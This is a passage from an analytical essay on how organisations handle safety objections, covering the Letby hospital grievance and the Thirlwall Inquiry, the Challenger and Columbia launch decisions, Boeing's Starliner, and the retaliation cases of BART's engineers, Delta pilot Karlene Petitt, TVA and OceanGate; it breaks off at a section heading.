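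Lady Justice Thirlwall led a public inquiry into events at the hospital, examining how it and others had responded to the deaths. She published her report on 15 September 2026. The health secretary told Parliament in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026) that it was not Thirlwall's role to look at the convictions. The response to the deaths can be described without reopening the question of guilt.

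Deaths on the unit rose in 2015 and 2016, and doctors raised the possibility of deliberate harm early on. Counsel's opening statements to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2024) describe how Annemarie Lawrence, who became the hospital's risk midwife in May 2016, read a review of the deaths and noticed that Letby was a common factor in most of them. Lawrence took this to the head of risk and safety, whom she remembers as "dismissive of her findings". The pattern did not prove anything, since a nurse who works many shifts will be present at many deaths, but the risk department could have checked it.

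Senior executives took their plans to an extraordinary board meeting in July 2016. The cause of the deaths was uncertain, and the board accepted what the executives had done or proposed. Ham argues that this delayed a police investigation. One non-executive director objected that Letby would pose a risk to patients even under supervision. Other board members appear to have sided with the chair, who thought the executives' actions were enough.

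The hospital moved Letby off the unit in July 2016, and she brought a grievance against the consultants, the senior doctors who had raised the alarm. The contents list of the Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report* dates the grievance from September 2016 to January 2017, so it ran alongside the concern about the deaths. Letby was entitled to complain, because her employer had moved her over colleagues' unproven suspicion that she was harming babies. But a grievance procedure is designed to decide whether an employer has treated someone fairly, not to find out why babies died.

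The hospital also sought medical answers. It asked the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, the professional body for children's doctors, to review the unit, and it commissioned reports from two other doctors. Managers had the college's full report as early as October 2016, according to the BBC's *Families' eight-year wait to see full Letby report*. The hospital published a redacted version four months later. According to Switalskis, a law firm acting for some of the families, one of the consultants, Dr Saladi, testified that the hospital used the review to discredit the department. The inquiry thought the college should have known from the start that the matter belonged with the police.

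Letby's grievance was upheld, and the result then affected the question of patient safety. HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, put the consultants' account of what followed to Tony Chambers, the chief executive at the time. The consultants said that Chambers and other executives pushed for Letby to return to work, citing the grievance result. They also said Chambers mentioned that consultants who resisted might be referred to the General Medical Council, which can end a doctor's career, and that executives arranged for them to write Letby a letter of apology as part of mediation.

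Lowden (2026) reported in *GMC referral ‘must never be used as a weapon’, says regulator* that the inquiry agreed with the doctors about the threat of referral. The regulator called the finding "deeply concerning". The hospital did not bring in the police until May 2017.

If the consultants' account is right, the executives treated a ruling about how colleagues had behaved towards Letby as a reason to return her to work with patients. A grievance panel could have judged the doctors' behaviour correctly on every point without finding out anything useful about the deaths. The mediation had a similar flaw, because it could only repair a relationship. The doctors were being asked to make peace with someone they suspected of killing their patients, before anyone with the power to investigate that suspicion had done so.

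The choice of who heard the grievance also mattered. The hospital used a nurse from outside, and counsel at the Thirlwall Inquiry (2024) asked her whether a nurse had been the best choice, given the friction between nurses and doctors. She replied that she had known nobody at the hospital and that it was unfair to ask her to look back now. It was reasonable to question her neutrality in a dispute between staff, but even a neutral panel would have lacked the means to explain the deaths.

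In their closing submissions to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025), the former managers accept that their relationship with the consultants broke down "towards the end of 2016 and into 2017". Ian Harvey, the former medical director, called the breakdown in communication one of the greatest regrets of his career. By the managers' own dates, the breakdown came after the doctors had raised their concerns, so it can't have prompted them. But the inquiry criticised a tribal and toxic culture at the hospital, so older friction may well have made it easier to see the dispute as personal.

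The inquiry's findings were much harsher than the managers' account. *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026) reports that the inquiry found dysfunctional management and a failure to understand the fundamentals of safeguarding, the duty to protect vulnerable people from harm. Nobody seemed to have understood that suspicion was enough to require action, even without certainty of guilt. According to Ham, the report also criticised the executives for obstructing a police investigation and acting to protect the hospital's reputation. In September 2026 police were investigating possible corporate manslaughter at the hospital and possible gross negligence manslaughter by three former senior managers.

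*The Lessons of the Lucy Letby Case*, by Hammond, a doctor and journalist who doubts the convictions, reports that the jury never saw the full grievance report. The inquiry released it in May 2026, according to Hammond, nearly ten years after the hospital received it and long after the grievance's result had taken effect. The problem with the procedure remains whether or not Letby is guilty, because even an innocent nurse needed a proper investigation of the deaths. Her successful grievance could not establish whether she had committed murder.

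The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* recommends a one-page protocol for managers who hear that a healthcare professional may have deliberately harmed a patient. Managers would have to act immediately on any suspicion raised in good faith, whether or not they believed it and even if the person who raised it had doubts. They could decide against further action only if the concern was obviously irrational or malicious, and they would have to record that judgement, so a manager who thought the doctors simply disliked a nurse would have to put that in writing. The recommendation covers only deliberate harm. If a doctor reported that a ward had too few nurses at night, the classification of that concern would still depend on whoever received it.

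## How decision meetings turn a technical objection into a question of rank and procedure

A safety objection can fail without becoming a personnel matter. Engineers warned of a danger the night before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, and again while the shuttle Columbia was in orbit in January 2003. In both cases their managers understood that the matter was technical, and nobody opened a conduct case. But much of the outcome depended on who was entitled to decide, who had to prove what, and whether a request had come through the right channel. Any organisation that flies rockets needs rules about these things, but a manager can apply them correctly without learning anything more about Challenger's seals or Columbia's wing.

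### The advice not to launch Challenger

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings to hold in hot gas. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. Since December 1982, NASA had officially treated the seal as having no backup, which meant its failure could destroy the shuttle. After several flights, engineers had found that gas had eroded the rings or blown soot past the first one.

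On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at Challenger's launch the next morning. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* uses testimony to reconstruct what followed. When Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site in Florida, heard that engineers at the company's Utah plant were worried, he told them to bring in Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, because this should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

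A teleconference between Utah, Florida and Marshall in Alabama began at about 8:45 that evening. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold rubber is stiff, and that sealing the joint with it would be like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The first ring would take longer to seal. But the joint opened slightly as pressure built up after ignition, and the second ring could be relied on only for about the first 0.17 seconds. If the first ring was slow to seal and then failed, the second might no longer be able to take over.

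Boisjoly's main evidence was the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C). That launch had produced the worst blow-by of any flight, with jet-black grease along wide arcs of two joints. Lund recommended that NASA wait to launch until the rings were at least 53°F.

Marshall's side had serious counter-arguments. Someone pointed out that blow-by had also occurred on a flight at 75°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, cited tests in which a ring still sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. He also cited two tests at 30°F, although those had not used a real joint. He objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might then not be able to fly until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not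 launch against the contractor's advice, which in effect gave Thiokol a veto.

When Marshall's staff asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying to get better data on cold rubber since October. Joseph Kilminster, who managed the booster programme at Thiokol, said he could not recommend launch either, and asked for five minutes off the call.

### What the charts left out

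O-ring damage on a flight at 75°F seemed to show that temperature didn't matter. The managers had compared only the seven flights with damaged O-rings, which were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the Rogers Commission later included the flights without damage, a link between temperature and damage appeared.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
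|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

All four of the coldest flights had damage, as did three of the warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four being among the seven damaged flights would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission could see the data when it chose where to divide the flights. The table also gives no direct evidence about launching at 26°F, since no shuttle had flown with rings colder than 53°F. But it would have answered the best argument against the engineers, which was that a warm flight had also had damage.

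Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes how the statistician Edward Tufte has emphasized this omission. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that Tufte had misunderstood their argument and assumed they had temperature data they lacked. They were mainly worried about gas getting past the seal, which Tufte's graph combined with erosion.

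The commission blamed both organisations because neither had ever analysed the full flight history. This seems fair. The engineers had a stronger case than their charts showed, but NASA's managers had months to ask for data on the missing flights, and asking for it that night would have kept the argument on the seal.

### The change of hats

Thiokol's break was meant to last five minutes but lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, opened it by saying the company had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing. Thompson walked up the table to the managers and sketched the joint on a pad, then stopped when he saw he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot and gave up for the same reason.

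Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision. According to Boisjoly, nobody polled the engineers, and no engineer had spoken in favour of launching before or after the break.

Lund was in the room, and his view mattered to Marshall, because he ran engineering. Thinking as a manager gave him no new information about cold rubber, but it let him weigh other things, such as how much uncertainty the company should accept. Mason and Lund recalled the discussion as unemotional and rational. They thought the facts could be read in different ways, that somebody had to make a judgement call, and that such calls belonged to management.

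Boisjoly partly agreed. He told the commission that management had every right to take an engineer's input and then decide, and that he saw no point in doing more after giving his view. Someone has to decide when experts are unsure, but the managers were also changing what Thiokol would tell NASA about the seal, and Marshall would see the new advice as the contractor's technical judgement.

When the teleconference resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. He said that cold was a concern but that the data were inconclusive. He also said that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not. Under a NASA classification that had been in place for three years, nobody was supposed to count on the second ring.

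Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle projects manager at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

### The reversal of the burden of proof

Before a shuttle flight, a contractor normally had to show that its hardware was ready, but that night, Lund testified, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail, so the launch went ahead. Lund said he didn't notice the reversal until several days later.

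The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. In the shutdown test described earlier, suppose the system had failed 3 times in 200 runs, against the agreed limit of 1%. A system exactly at the limit would fail 3 or more times in about 32% of such tests, and a system with twice the permitted failure rate would fail 3 times or fewer in about 43% of them. The team therefore can't tell from these results whether the system meets the limit. With the same evidence, the release waits if the team must prove the system safe, but goes ahead if the engineer must prove it unsafe.

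At Thiokol, too, uncertainty was used to argue both sides. At the start of the evening, the engineers wanted to wait because they didn't know what happened below 53°F. After the break, the lack of conclusive data became part of the case for launching. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of the joints on Challenger's boosters held the next morning and only one failed. Boisjoly claimed that cold made failure more likely, but he was expected to prove that the seals would fail, which a claim about likelihood can't do even when it is true.

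### Who was supposed to know

The people with authority over the whole launch never heard the argument. NASA ranked its shuttle managers by level. Marshall's project offices were at Level III, Arnold Aldrich ran the shuttle programme at Level II, and Jesse Moore was at headquarters at Level I. Early in the evening, Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, suggested alerting Aldrich. Reinartz told the commission that he had decided against it.

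He and Mulloy did call Aldrich at about 11:30 that night. They told him that heavy seas were driving off the ships that recovered the boosters, so NASA might lose some parachutes. They did not mention the O-rings. The launch rules covered weather in the recovery area, but only as advisory, and set no temperature limit for the joints. Mulloy explained to the commission that the seal was "clearly a Level III issue that had been resolved".

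General Donald Kutyna, a commission member, said that if he had argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Mulloy answered that he had told William Lucas, Marshall's director, at five that morning. But Lucas was outside the chain that approved launches, and he told nobody in it. He testified that he had understood the agreement was unanimous, and that he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. The launch director said he would not have launched. Both were speaking after seven people had died, so we should be somewhat skeptical of their certainty, but they should have had the chance to decide.

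Paperwork had already made the problem less visible. In July 1985, after inspectors found that the first ring in a different joint had never sealed, Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint", which required each readiness review to address the problem before the next flight. He then waived it for every flight up to Challenger. In December, Marshall had Thiokol request that the problem be closed in Marshall's tracking system, although the company was still looking for a repair. When a commissioner asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had made the request, why he had done so, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's head of engineering wanted old problems off the list.

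Marshall's staff recorded the seal problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry an error. The people who checked the readiness review against the list of open problems therefore had no reason to bring up the seal. According to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald told the commission about the teleconference.

### Columbia and the missing requirement

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam roughly two feet long broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour, according to a NASA case study (2013). The launch cameras had not captured the impact well enough to show the damage, so engineers asked through three routes for the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

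- Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the launch site. Hale knew how to request military pictures from an earlier job and agreed to explore it, according to the accident board's account published by Spaceflight Now.
- Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, telephoned Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager at the Johnson Space Center in Houston.
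- Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, emailed the head of Johnson's shuttle engineering office.

None of the people who wanted pictures of Columbia used the official route, which ran through a flight controller. On 22 January Austin and Hale each enquired informally with the Defense Department, and military staff began to look into it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard about the enquiries and asked senior colleagues whether anyone had a requirement for the pictures, and none of them did. She didn't ask the team assessing the damage, and she had the request stopped that same day.

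A manager about to redirect military equipment has good reason to ask who wants it and why. But a "requirement" here meant that someone with the right standing had declared that the flight needed the pictures. Rocha's team wanted the pictures to find out whether the damage was dangerous, and the surest way to establish a requirement was to show that it was. Like the engineers at Thiokol, they had to prove the danger before anyone would help them investigate it.

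Because Rocha had requested the pictures through the engineering department instead of the mission's own managers, the managers thought they were something engineers would like but the flight didn't need. The next day a NASA official told the military that the foam strike was not a major problem and that the episode had shown the need to send requests through official channels. Rocha wrote an angry email about the refusal but didn't send it because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

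Ham's decision also rested on the fact that foam had struck shuttles on many flights without causing a disaster, and on her doubt that the crew could do much about any damage. If she was right about the crew, the pictures would have been useless no matter who asked for them. Both points were reasonable to debate, but the engineers studying the strike needed to be part of that debate.

Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. Later that year the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, said it was unknown whether pictures would have changed the outcome, the journalist Tim Furniss reported. The board concluded that NASA might have been able to send another shuttle to rescue the crew if it had learned of the damage early enough. It also found that NASA could have worked out the effect of the impact without the refused pictures, from information it already had, according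 to a list of findings on Spaceflight Now.

Route Fifty's *Crash probe panel urges in-flight shuttle imagery* (2003) reports that in April the board recommended that pictures of the shuttle in orbit be "a standard requirement" for every flight. An engineer would then no longer have to find someone with the authority to request them.

### Ordinary rules or pressure to launch

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the Challenger accident to what she called the normalisation of deviance, rejecting the explanation that managers cared more about the schedule than about the crew. Engineers find unexpected damage, study it, and conclude that the part still has enough margin to fly. When the next flight brings slightly worse damage, they judge it against the damage they have already accepted. No step seems reckless to the people taking it. By January 1986,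 managers at Thiokol and Marshall had spent years signing documents that called O-ring erosion an acceptable risk.

Vaughan also argued that the people on the teleconference were following the rules of their workplace. One unwritten rule was that engineers must support their claims with numbers, and Boisjoly's photographs and experience did not satisfy it. His colleagues at Thiokol followed the same rule, which may help explain why they struggled to answer Marshall.

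The commission's record supports much of this. The original designers had expected no erosion. By 1985 a ring had lost 0.171 inches, more than twice the latest model's maximum, and the shuttle kept flying. Feynman compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving each attempt makes the next seem safer.

The commission nevertheless put more weight on managerial choice. It concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself, at Marshall's urging and against its engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly felt his managers were under a lot of pressure, but Mason testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, says the commission's interpretation "has dominated discourse about Challenger".

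NASA had called off a launch earlier on 27 January because of crosswinds. This seems to favour Vaughan, since an agency willing to risk a crew to save a day would presumably have launched anyway. But the crosswinds delayed the launch by a day, whereas Mulloy feared that a 53°F limit could stop launches until April. Managers who accept a day's delay may still resist a delay of months.

Vaughan's view can explain the reversed burden of proof, even though Lund and Boisjoly both said it was the opposite of normal practice. Marshall's managers routinely attacked contractors' reasoning, and contractors routinely came to them recommending a launch. Tough questions make a launch less likely when the contractor recommends launching, but more likely when the contractor recommends waiting. This fits well with Hardy's testimony that the discussion was like many earlier ones.

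Vaughan's claim that managers followed the rules is harder to defend in the case of the launch constraint. As she stressed, waivers were an ordinary part of NASA's procedures, but those procedures also required project managers to report launch constraints to Level II, which apparently did not know about this one. Mason also chose to leave the engineers out of the final discussion. Years of accepted damage made that choice easier, but the procedures did not require it.

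Vaughan thought the pressure to launch had become so much a part of ordinary judgement that managers no longer noticed it. This makes the two accounts difficult to separate, since a manager could honestly say he felt no pressure if either were true. The Columbia board, which drew on Vaughan's work, used both kinds of explanation. It described how NASA had come to accept foam strikes, as well as the intense pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by a set date. According to Spaceflight Now, it held that management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

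### Starliner, where people really did dislike each other

Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the space station in June 2024 on its first flight with a crew. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement before the team recovered four of the thrusters. NASA and Boeing spent the summer arguing about whether the astronauts should come home in the capsule. By then NASA had formal procedures for dissent, which it had lacked the night before Challenger's launch.

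NASA published its investigation in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that the investigators drew on 66 interviews for their organisational findings. One person told them, "There was yelling in meetings." Another said that some people "just don't like each other very much" and that this had shown during the mission. Several interviewees brought up unprofessional behaviour without being asked.

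Engineers had a real technical disagreement and said they had too little time to study the data. Some thought that strong personalities at NASA and Boeing were lobbying for the capsule instead of analysing it. One said that arguing the other side felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them for fear of missing the one where managers would decide about the crew. Some also felt that Boeing should have had to show the capsule was safe, instead of NASA having to show it was unsafe.

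The interviews suggest more than one reason for the hostility. The remark about people who didn't like each other suggests that old feuds were affecting a technical argument. But another interviewee, quoted in The Independent's *Spacecraft that left astronauts stranded in space was one of Nasa’s worst*, said there was no clear path for resolving conflicts between the teams, and that this led to "a lot of frayed relationships". By that account, the unresolved argument caused the bad feeling, though old feuds could have played a part in the same meeting.

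NASA's outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, had a much better impression at the time. Panel members sat in on the deliberations and saw a "healthy safety culture", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Praises NASA’s Response To Starliner CFT Anomalies* (2024). The panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) praised NASA for "demanding proof that the mission was safe", in a passage quoted by The Spokesman-Review. That praise contradicts what some interviewees felt about the burden of proof.

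The two accounts may describe different meetings, since interviewees placed many of the hostile ones early in the mission. People may also behave better when safety advisers are watching. NASA's final decision, to bring the capsule back empty in September 2024, fits the panel's description. On the way down another thruster failed, leaving only one working thruster for that direction of control. The investigators found that if it had failed too, a crew on board would have died.

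The panel later became more critical. According to Gizmodo, it concluded that NASA should have declared a mishap or a serious close call while the capsule was still in orbit, and that not doing so left people unsure for far too long who owned the risk and who could decide. At Thiokol, everyone knew the managers had the authority to decide, and they used it to end the argument. During the Starliner flight, uncertainty about authority helped prolong the argument and gave people more time to fall out with one another.

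The investigators recorded the shouting but named three other root causes: NASA's hands-off supervision of Boeing in the programme's early years, weak systems engineering at Boeing, and a culture that accepted extra risk to have two companies able to fly crews. NASA acknowledged that its wish for two providers had influenced engineering decisions, and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Boeing said it had made technical corrections and significant changes to its culture. The redesigns will take longer, and no astronauts will fly on Starliner until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

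## How the objector becomes the subject of discipline, investigation or medical referral

An engineer who loses an argument about a hazard, as Roger Boisjoly did the night before Challenger's launch, can still be seen as a competent engineer with a point of view. That changes when the employer opens a file on the engineer. Suppose the company in the shutdown example investigates whether the engineer had permission to run the 200 tests. The investigator asks for the engineer's emails and past appraisals but not for the test log, because the log has no bearing on permission. The engineer, who began as a witness to a fault in the system, now has to answer questions about their own behaviour, and the 3% has yet to be investigated.

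The company may have good reason to look into an objector's conduct or health, because people who report hazards can also break rules, bully colleagues or fall ill. It recasts the objection only if it investigates the objector instead of the hazard.

Outsiders rarely see enough of these files to judge whether the employer's stated reason was the real one. Four American cases are exceptions because they led to lawsuits, rulings or a public inquiry, but only one produced a lasting decision on that question.

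### Three engineers at a new railway

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) opened around San Francisco in September 1972, with computers controlling the speed and stopping of its trains. While contractors were still building it, two of BART's engineers, Holger Hjortsvang and Max Blankenzee, became worried about this automatic train control. They told their managers, in person and in writing, and the response was "don't make trouble", according to the encyclopedia entry *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*. A third engineer, Robert Bruder, reported sloppy work by the contractors installing the equipment, but managers ignored him.

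In November 1971 the three went in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. The board heard the technical argument in February 1972. A consulting engineer presented the criticisms of the control system, and representatives of Westinghouse, its supplier, defended it. The board backed management by ten votes to two, though the Online Ethics Center mentions another version in which the vote was eight to two.

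Managers then worked out who had talked to Helix, the board member. In early March they told the three engineers to resign or be fired, and when all three refused, BART dismissed them without giving written reasons. Friedlander, who wrote about the case, reports that Hjortsvang, one of the three, said the general manager had accused them of disloyalty. Hjortsvang called the approach to Helix a last attempt to get management's attention, and had thought the worst outcome would be for Helix to go public. Because the board sits above the managers, the engineers had taken their objection up within the organisation, and had been disloyal at most to their managers.

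The engineers sued for $885,000. Officers of the California Society of Professional Engineers supported them and pressed for a state inquiry. In 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers submitted a brief to the court, arguing that an engineer's duty to protect the public should count as part of the employment contract. The engineers settled soon afterwards for a small fraction of what they had sought, so no court decided whether disloyalty was the real reason for the dismissals or whether it justified them. The institute later gave the three engineers an award for service in the public interest.

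On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART opened, a crystal in a train's control equipment failed. The train did not slow down at Fremont station and ran off the end of the track, injuring several people. The engineers had criticised the development and testing of the whole system but had not predicted this fault, so the accident only partly supports their criticism. BART later added a $1.3 million backup to the train protection system, though Westinghouse still considered the backup unnecessary.

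### A pilot's safety report goes to a psychiatrist

Karlene Petitt was a first officer, or co-pilot, at Delta Air Lines. On 28 January 2016 she gave two senior managers, Captains Steven Dickson and Jim Graham, a 43-page report on the safety culture of the airline's flight operations. It covered pilot fatigue, training, training records and Delta's programme for managing safety risks. Scott Morris, a judge at the U.S. Department of Labor, described what happened next in his *Decision and Order Granting Relief* (2020).

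Delta sent Kelley Nabors, a manager who handled equal opportunity complaints, to interview Petitt. An in-house lawyer had prepared the questions, which covered pilot fatigue and falsified training records as well as Petitt's conduct. Delta later argued that Nabors was not qualified to consider safety issues. The three-hour interview left Nabors concerned about what Petitt had told her. Two days later the lawyer told colleagues that it sounded "very much like there were mental fitness issues in play". Within another week Graham had referred Petitt for a psychiatric evaluation under Section 15 of the pilots' contract, and Delta stopped her from flying.

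Parts of Petitt's objection were now treated as possible symptoms. Delta's staff told the psychiatrist, David Altman, that she had memory problems because she kept raising things that managers had already explained to her. Altman later said that these "memory issues" included wearing her uniform at public presentations. Her fear that people in flight operations were out to harm her was treated as another warning sign. The lawyer also sent Altman the safety report.

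Altman diagnosed Petitt with bipolar disorder. Her own examiners, doctors at the Mayo Clinic, found no psychiatric disorder, and a third doctor, whom both sides had accepted, found her fit to fly. The process kept her from flying for 22 months.

Delta argued that Graham could hardly have ignored the airline's top doctor on a question of a pilot's mental health. It pointed to the 2015 crash in which a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. The argument is good in general, and Morris called Section 15 a valuable tool when airlines use it properly. But Graham had first suggested a Section 15 in an email on 9 November 2015, four months before the interview and six days after Petitt had written to the company about safety. He reasoned that if she could not "embrace and understand the reasons behind our actions", she might not make safe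 decisions in flight.

Nobody at the hearing questioned Petitt's flying, and Graham had not asked her direct supervisor about her mental health. Graham testified that the safety report itself had influenced him. Morris found no knowing conspiracy but concluded that Delta had manipulated a process to get the result it wanted. He added that even if Petitt had sounded paranoid in the interview, some paranoia was not unreasonable in someone who had reported a large airline's safety practices.

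The case lasted more than six years. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Order Granting Complainant's Motion to Direct Respondent to Publish and Post* (2022) describes the early stages, and the department's case summaries cover the appeal.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which screens these complaints, dismisses Petitt's for lack of evidence |
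| December 2020 | Morris finds retaliation, awards $500,000 and the top first officer's pay, and orders Delta to send his ruling to its pilots |
| March 2022 | An appeal board upholds the finding of retaliation but cancels the $500,000 and the pay award |
| June 2022 | Morris gives Delta 30 days to publish the 2020 ruling, which it still has not done |
| October 2022 | Morris approves a settlement |

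The appeal board thought the evidence of Petitt's distress and damaged reputation was too thin to justify $500,000. It sent the question back to Morris, who could reopen the record, according to U.S. Department of Labor summaries. The board also held that a Section 15 referral counts as a punishment only in some circumstances, such as when the employer makes it in bad faith. Morris had treated any such referral as a punishment.

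Some accounts of the case leave out the appeal. AVweb's *Delta Abandons Appeal Of Pilot Suspension Award* describes a complete legal victory and a $500,000 award. The settlement was confidential, so the amount Delta paid is not public. Petitt's lawyers called its terms "consistent with" the 2020 ruling, according to The Independent's *Delta Air settles with pilot who raised safety concerns*.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) looked into Petitt's safety concerns separately and took no action on several of them. But in late 2016, while Delta was still keeping her out of the cockpit, the FAA told her it had confirmed that the airline was not counting the time pilots spent flying to their assignments towards their maximum working day. Delta changed the policy, CBS News reported, and the FAA took no enforcement action. In May 2019 the FAA opened another investigation, into Delta's safety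 management system. Two months later the Senate confirmed Dickson, by then retired from Delta, as head of the FAA by 52 votes to 40. Democrats had objected that he left Petitt's case out of a questionnaire about legal proceedings, according to Claims Journal (2022).

### A harassment complaint at a nuclear utility

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a utility owned by the US government, runs nuclear plants under licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC staff said two TVA employees had raised concerns about a chilling effect on safety reporting. One, Michael McBrearty, worked at the Sequoyah plant, where he had also questioned how TVA handled two technical violations, according to Nuclear Employer Alert's *NRC Cites TVA, Two Senior Leaders for Discrimination Violations*. The other, Beth Wetzel, worked in the corporate licensing office.

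In March 2018 Wetzel's manager, Erin Henderson, complained in writing that staff including Wetzel and McBrearty were trying to intimidate and undermine her. Henderson believed that McBrearty was targeting her because she had started an investigation into his relationship with a colleague. TVA gave the complaint to one of its own lawyers. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2021), a ruling by the NRC's administrative judges, the lawyer reported in May that McBrearty had harassed Henderson and broken federal law. TVA put McBrearty on paid leave, and he resigned that August to take another job.

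The lawyer reached no conclusion about Wetzel in his first report. Earlier that month, she had emailed Joseph Shea, the vice president above Henderson, accusing Henderson of "a longstanding pattern of using TVA processes as punitive and retaliatory tools". More emails and texts followed. In his final report, the lawyer found some of these criticisms unsubstantiated and others too vague to pursue. He also decided that Wetzel had repeated them to the point of disrespect. Other TVA lawyers recommended dismissing her for harassment and retaliation against Henderson. An internal panel that checks dismissals for reprisals found no reprisal, and TVA dismissed Wetzel in January 2019.

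*NRC Fines TVA More Than $600,000 for Discrimination Violations* reports that in August 2020 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cited the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) for four violations with a penalty of $606,942, banned Shea from nuclear work for five years and issued a notice of violation to Henderson. The staff argued that the harassment investigation was a pretext and that the investigators had set out to confirm Henderson's complaint. TVA replied that it had acted in response to unprofessional conduct.

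The *Memorandum and Order* (2020) of the NRC's own Atomic Safety and Licensing Board then suspended the ban on Shea until he could have a hearing, because the NRC staff had produced no evidence that TVA's lawyers and its internal panel were providing cover for him. The NRC's commissioners agreed unanimously, and in January 2021 the staff dropped the cases against both managers.

That November another board dismissed three of the four violations against TVA. The law the NRC's staff had used covers only reprisals that affect an employee's pay or working conditions. The board held that a colleague's complaint, the investigation that followed and 83 days of paid leave did not qualify. It also asked how an employer could know whether a safety concern was behind a complaint before investigating it. That is a fair question, especially since Henderson was herself alleging retaliation.

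The fourth violation concerned Wetzel's dismissal, and the board wanted a hearing on it. The board thought the evidence against TVA was scant, but Shea had read Henderson's complaint before he decided to dismiss Wetzel, and the complaint mentioned that she might have prompted an NRC inspection. The hearing never took place. Within days the staff withdrew all four violations and the penalty, according to *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA*, published by Pillsbury, the law firm that had defended TVA.

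The 2020 penalty therefore does not prove that TVA retaliated, but no judge decided why TVA had dismissed Wetzel. Even the hearing before the board would have addressed her dismissal, not whether TVA's staff were afraid to report safety problems, which was the original concern.

### OceanGate and its former employee

OceanGate built a submersible called Titan, with a hull made largely of carbon fibre, to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, told the chief executive, Stockton Rush, that the vessel was unsafe. In January 2018, after Lochridge put his concerns in an inspection report, OceanGate dismissed him. He complained to OSHA. The company sued him, claiming that he had revealed confidential information, and he countersued for wrongful dismissal. They settled before a court could test either side's account.

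Titan imploded on a dive in June 2023, killing Rush and four others. Lochridge told a Coast Guard hearing the following year that it was "inevitable" that something would happen, according to Michigan Public (2025). Other former employees testified that OceanGate routinely put profits ahead of safety and silenced critics.

In August 2025 the Coast Guard published a report of more than 300 pages on the Titan submersible, with 17 safety recommendations. It found that OceanGate's leaders had dismissed safety concerns and failed to test and certify the vessel properly (U.S. Coast Guard, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). According to DredgeWire's *OceanGate Submersible Implosion Findings* (2025), the report also found that they had intimidated employees who raised alarms, partly through a "SLAPP" suit (a lawsuit intended to silence a critic)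 against a whistleblower.

These findings strongly support Lochridge, but the implosion doesn't confirm every flaw he reported, because OceanGate had replaced the hull he reported on before the fatal dive took place. His complaint about inadequate testing, however, applied to both hulls.

The report also criticised OSHA, an authority independent of Lochridge's employer, for failing to follow up his 2018 complaint properly. Better communication between OSHA and the Coast Guard might have led OceanGate to comply with the regulations or give up its Titanic trips, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable*.

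### What each accusation ruled out

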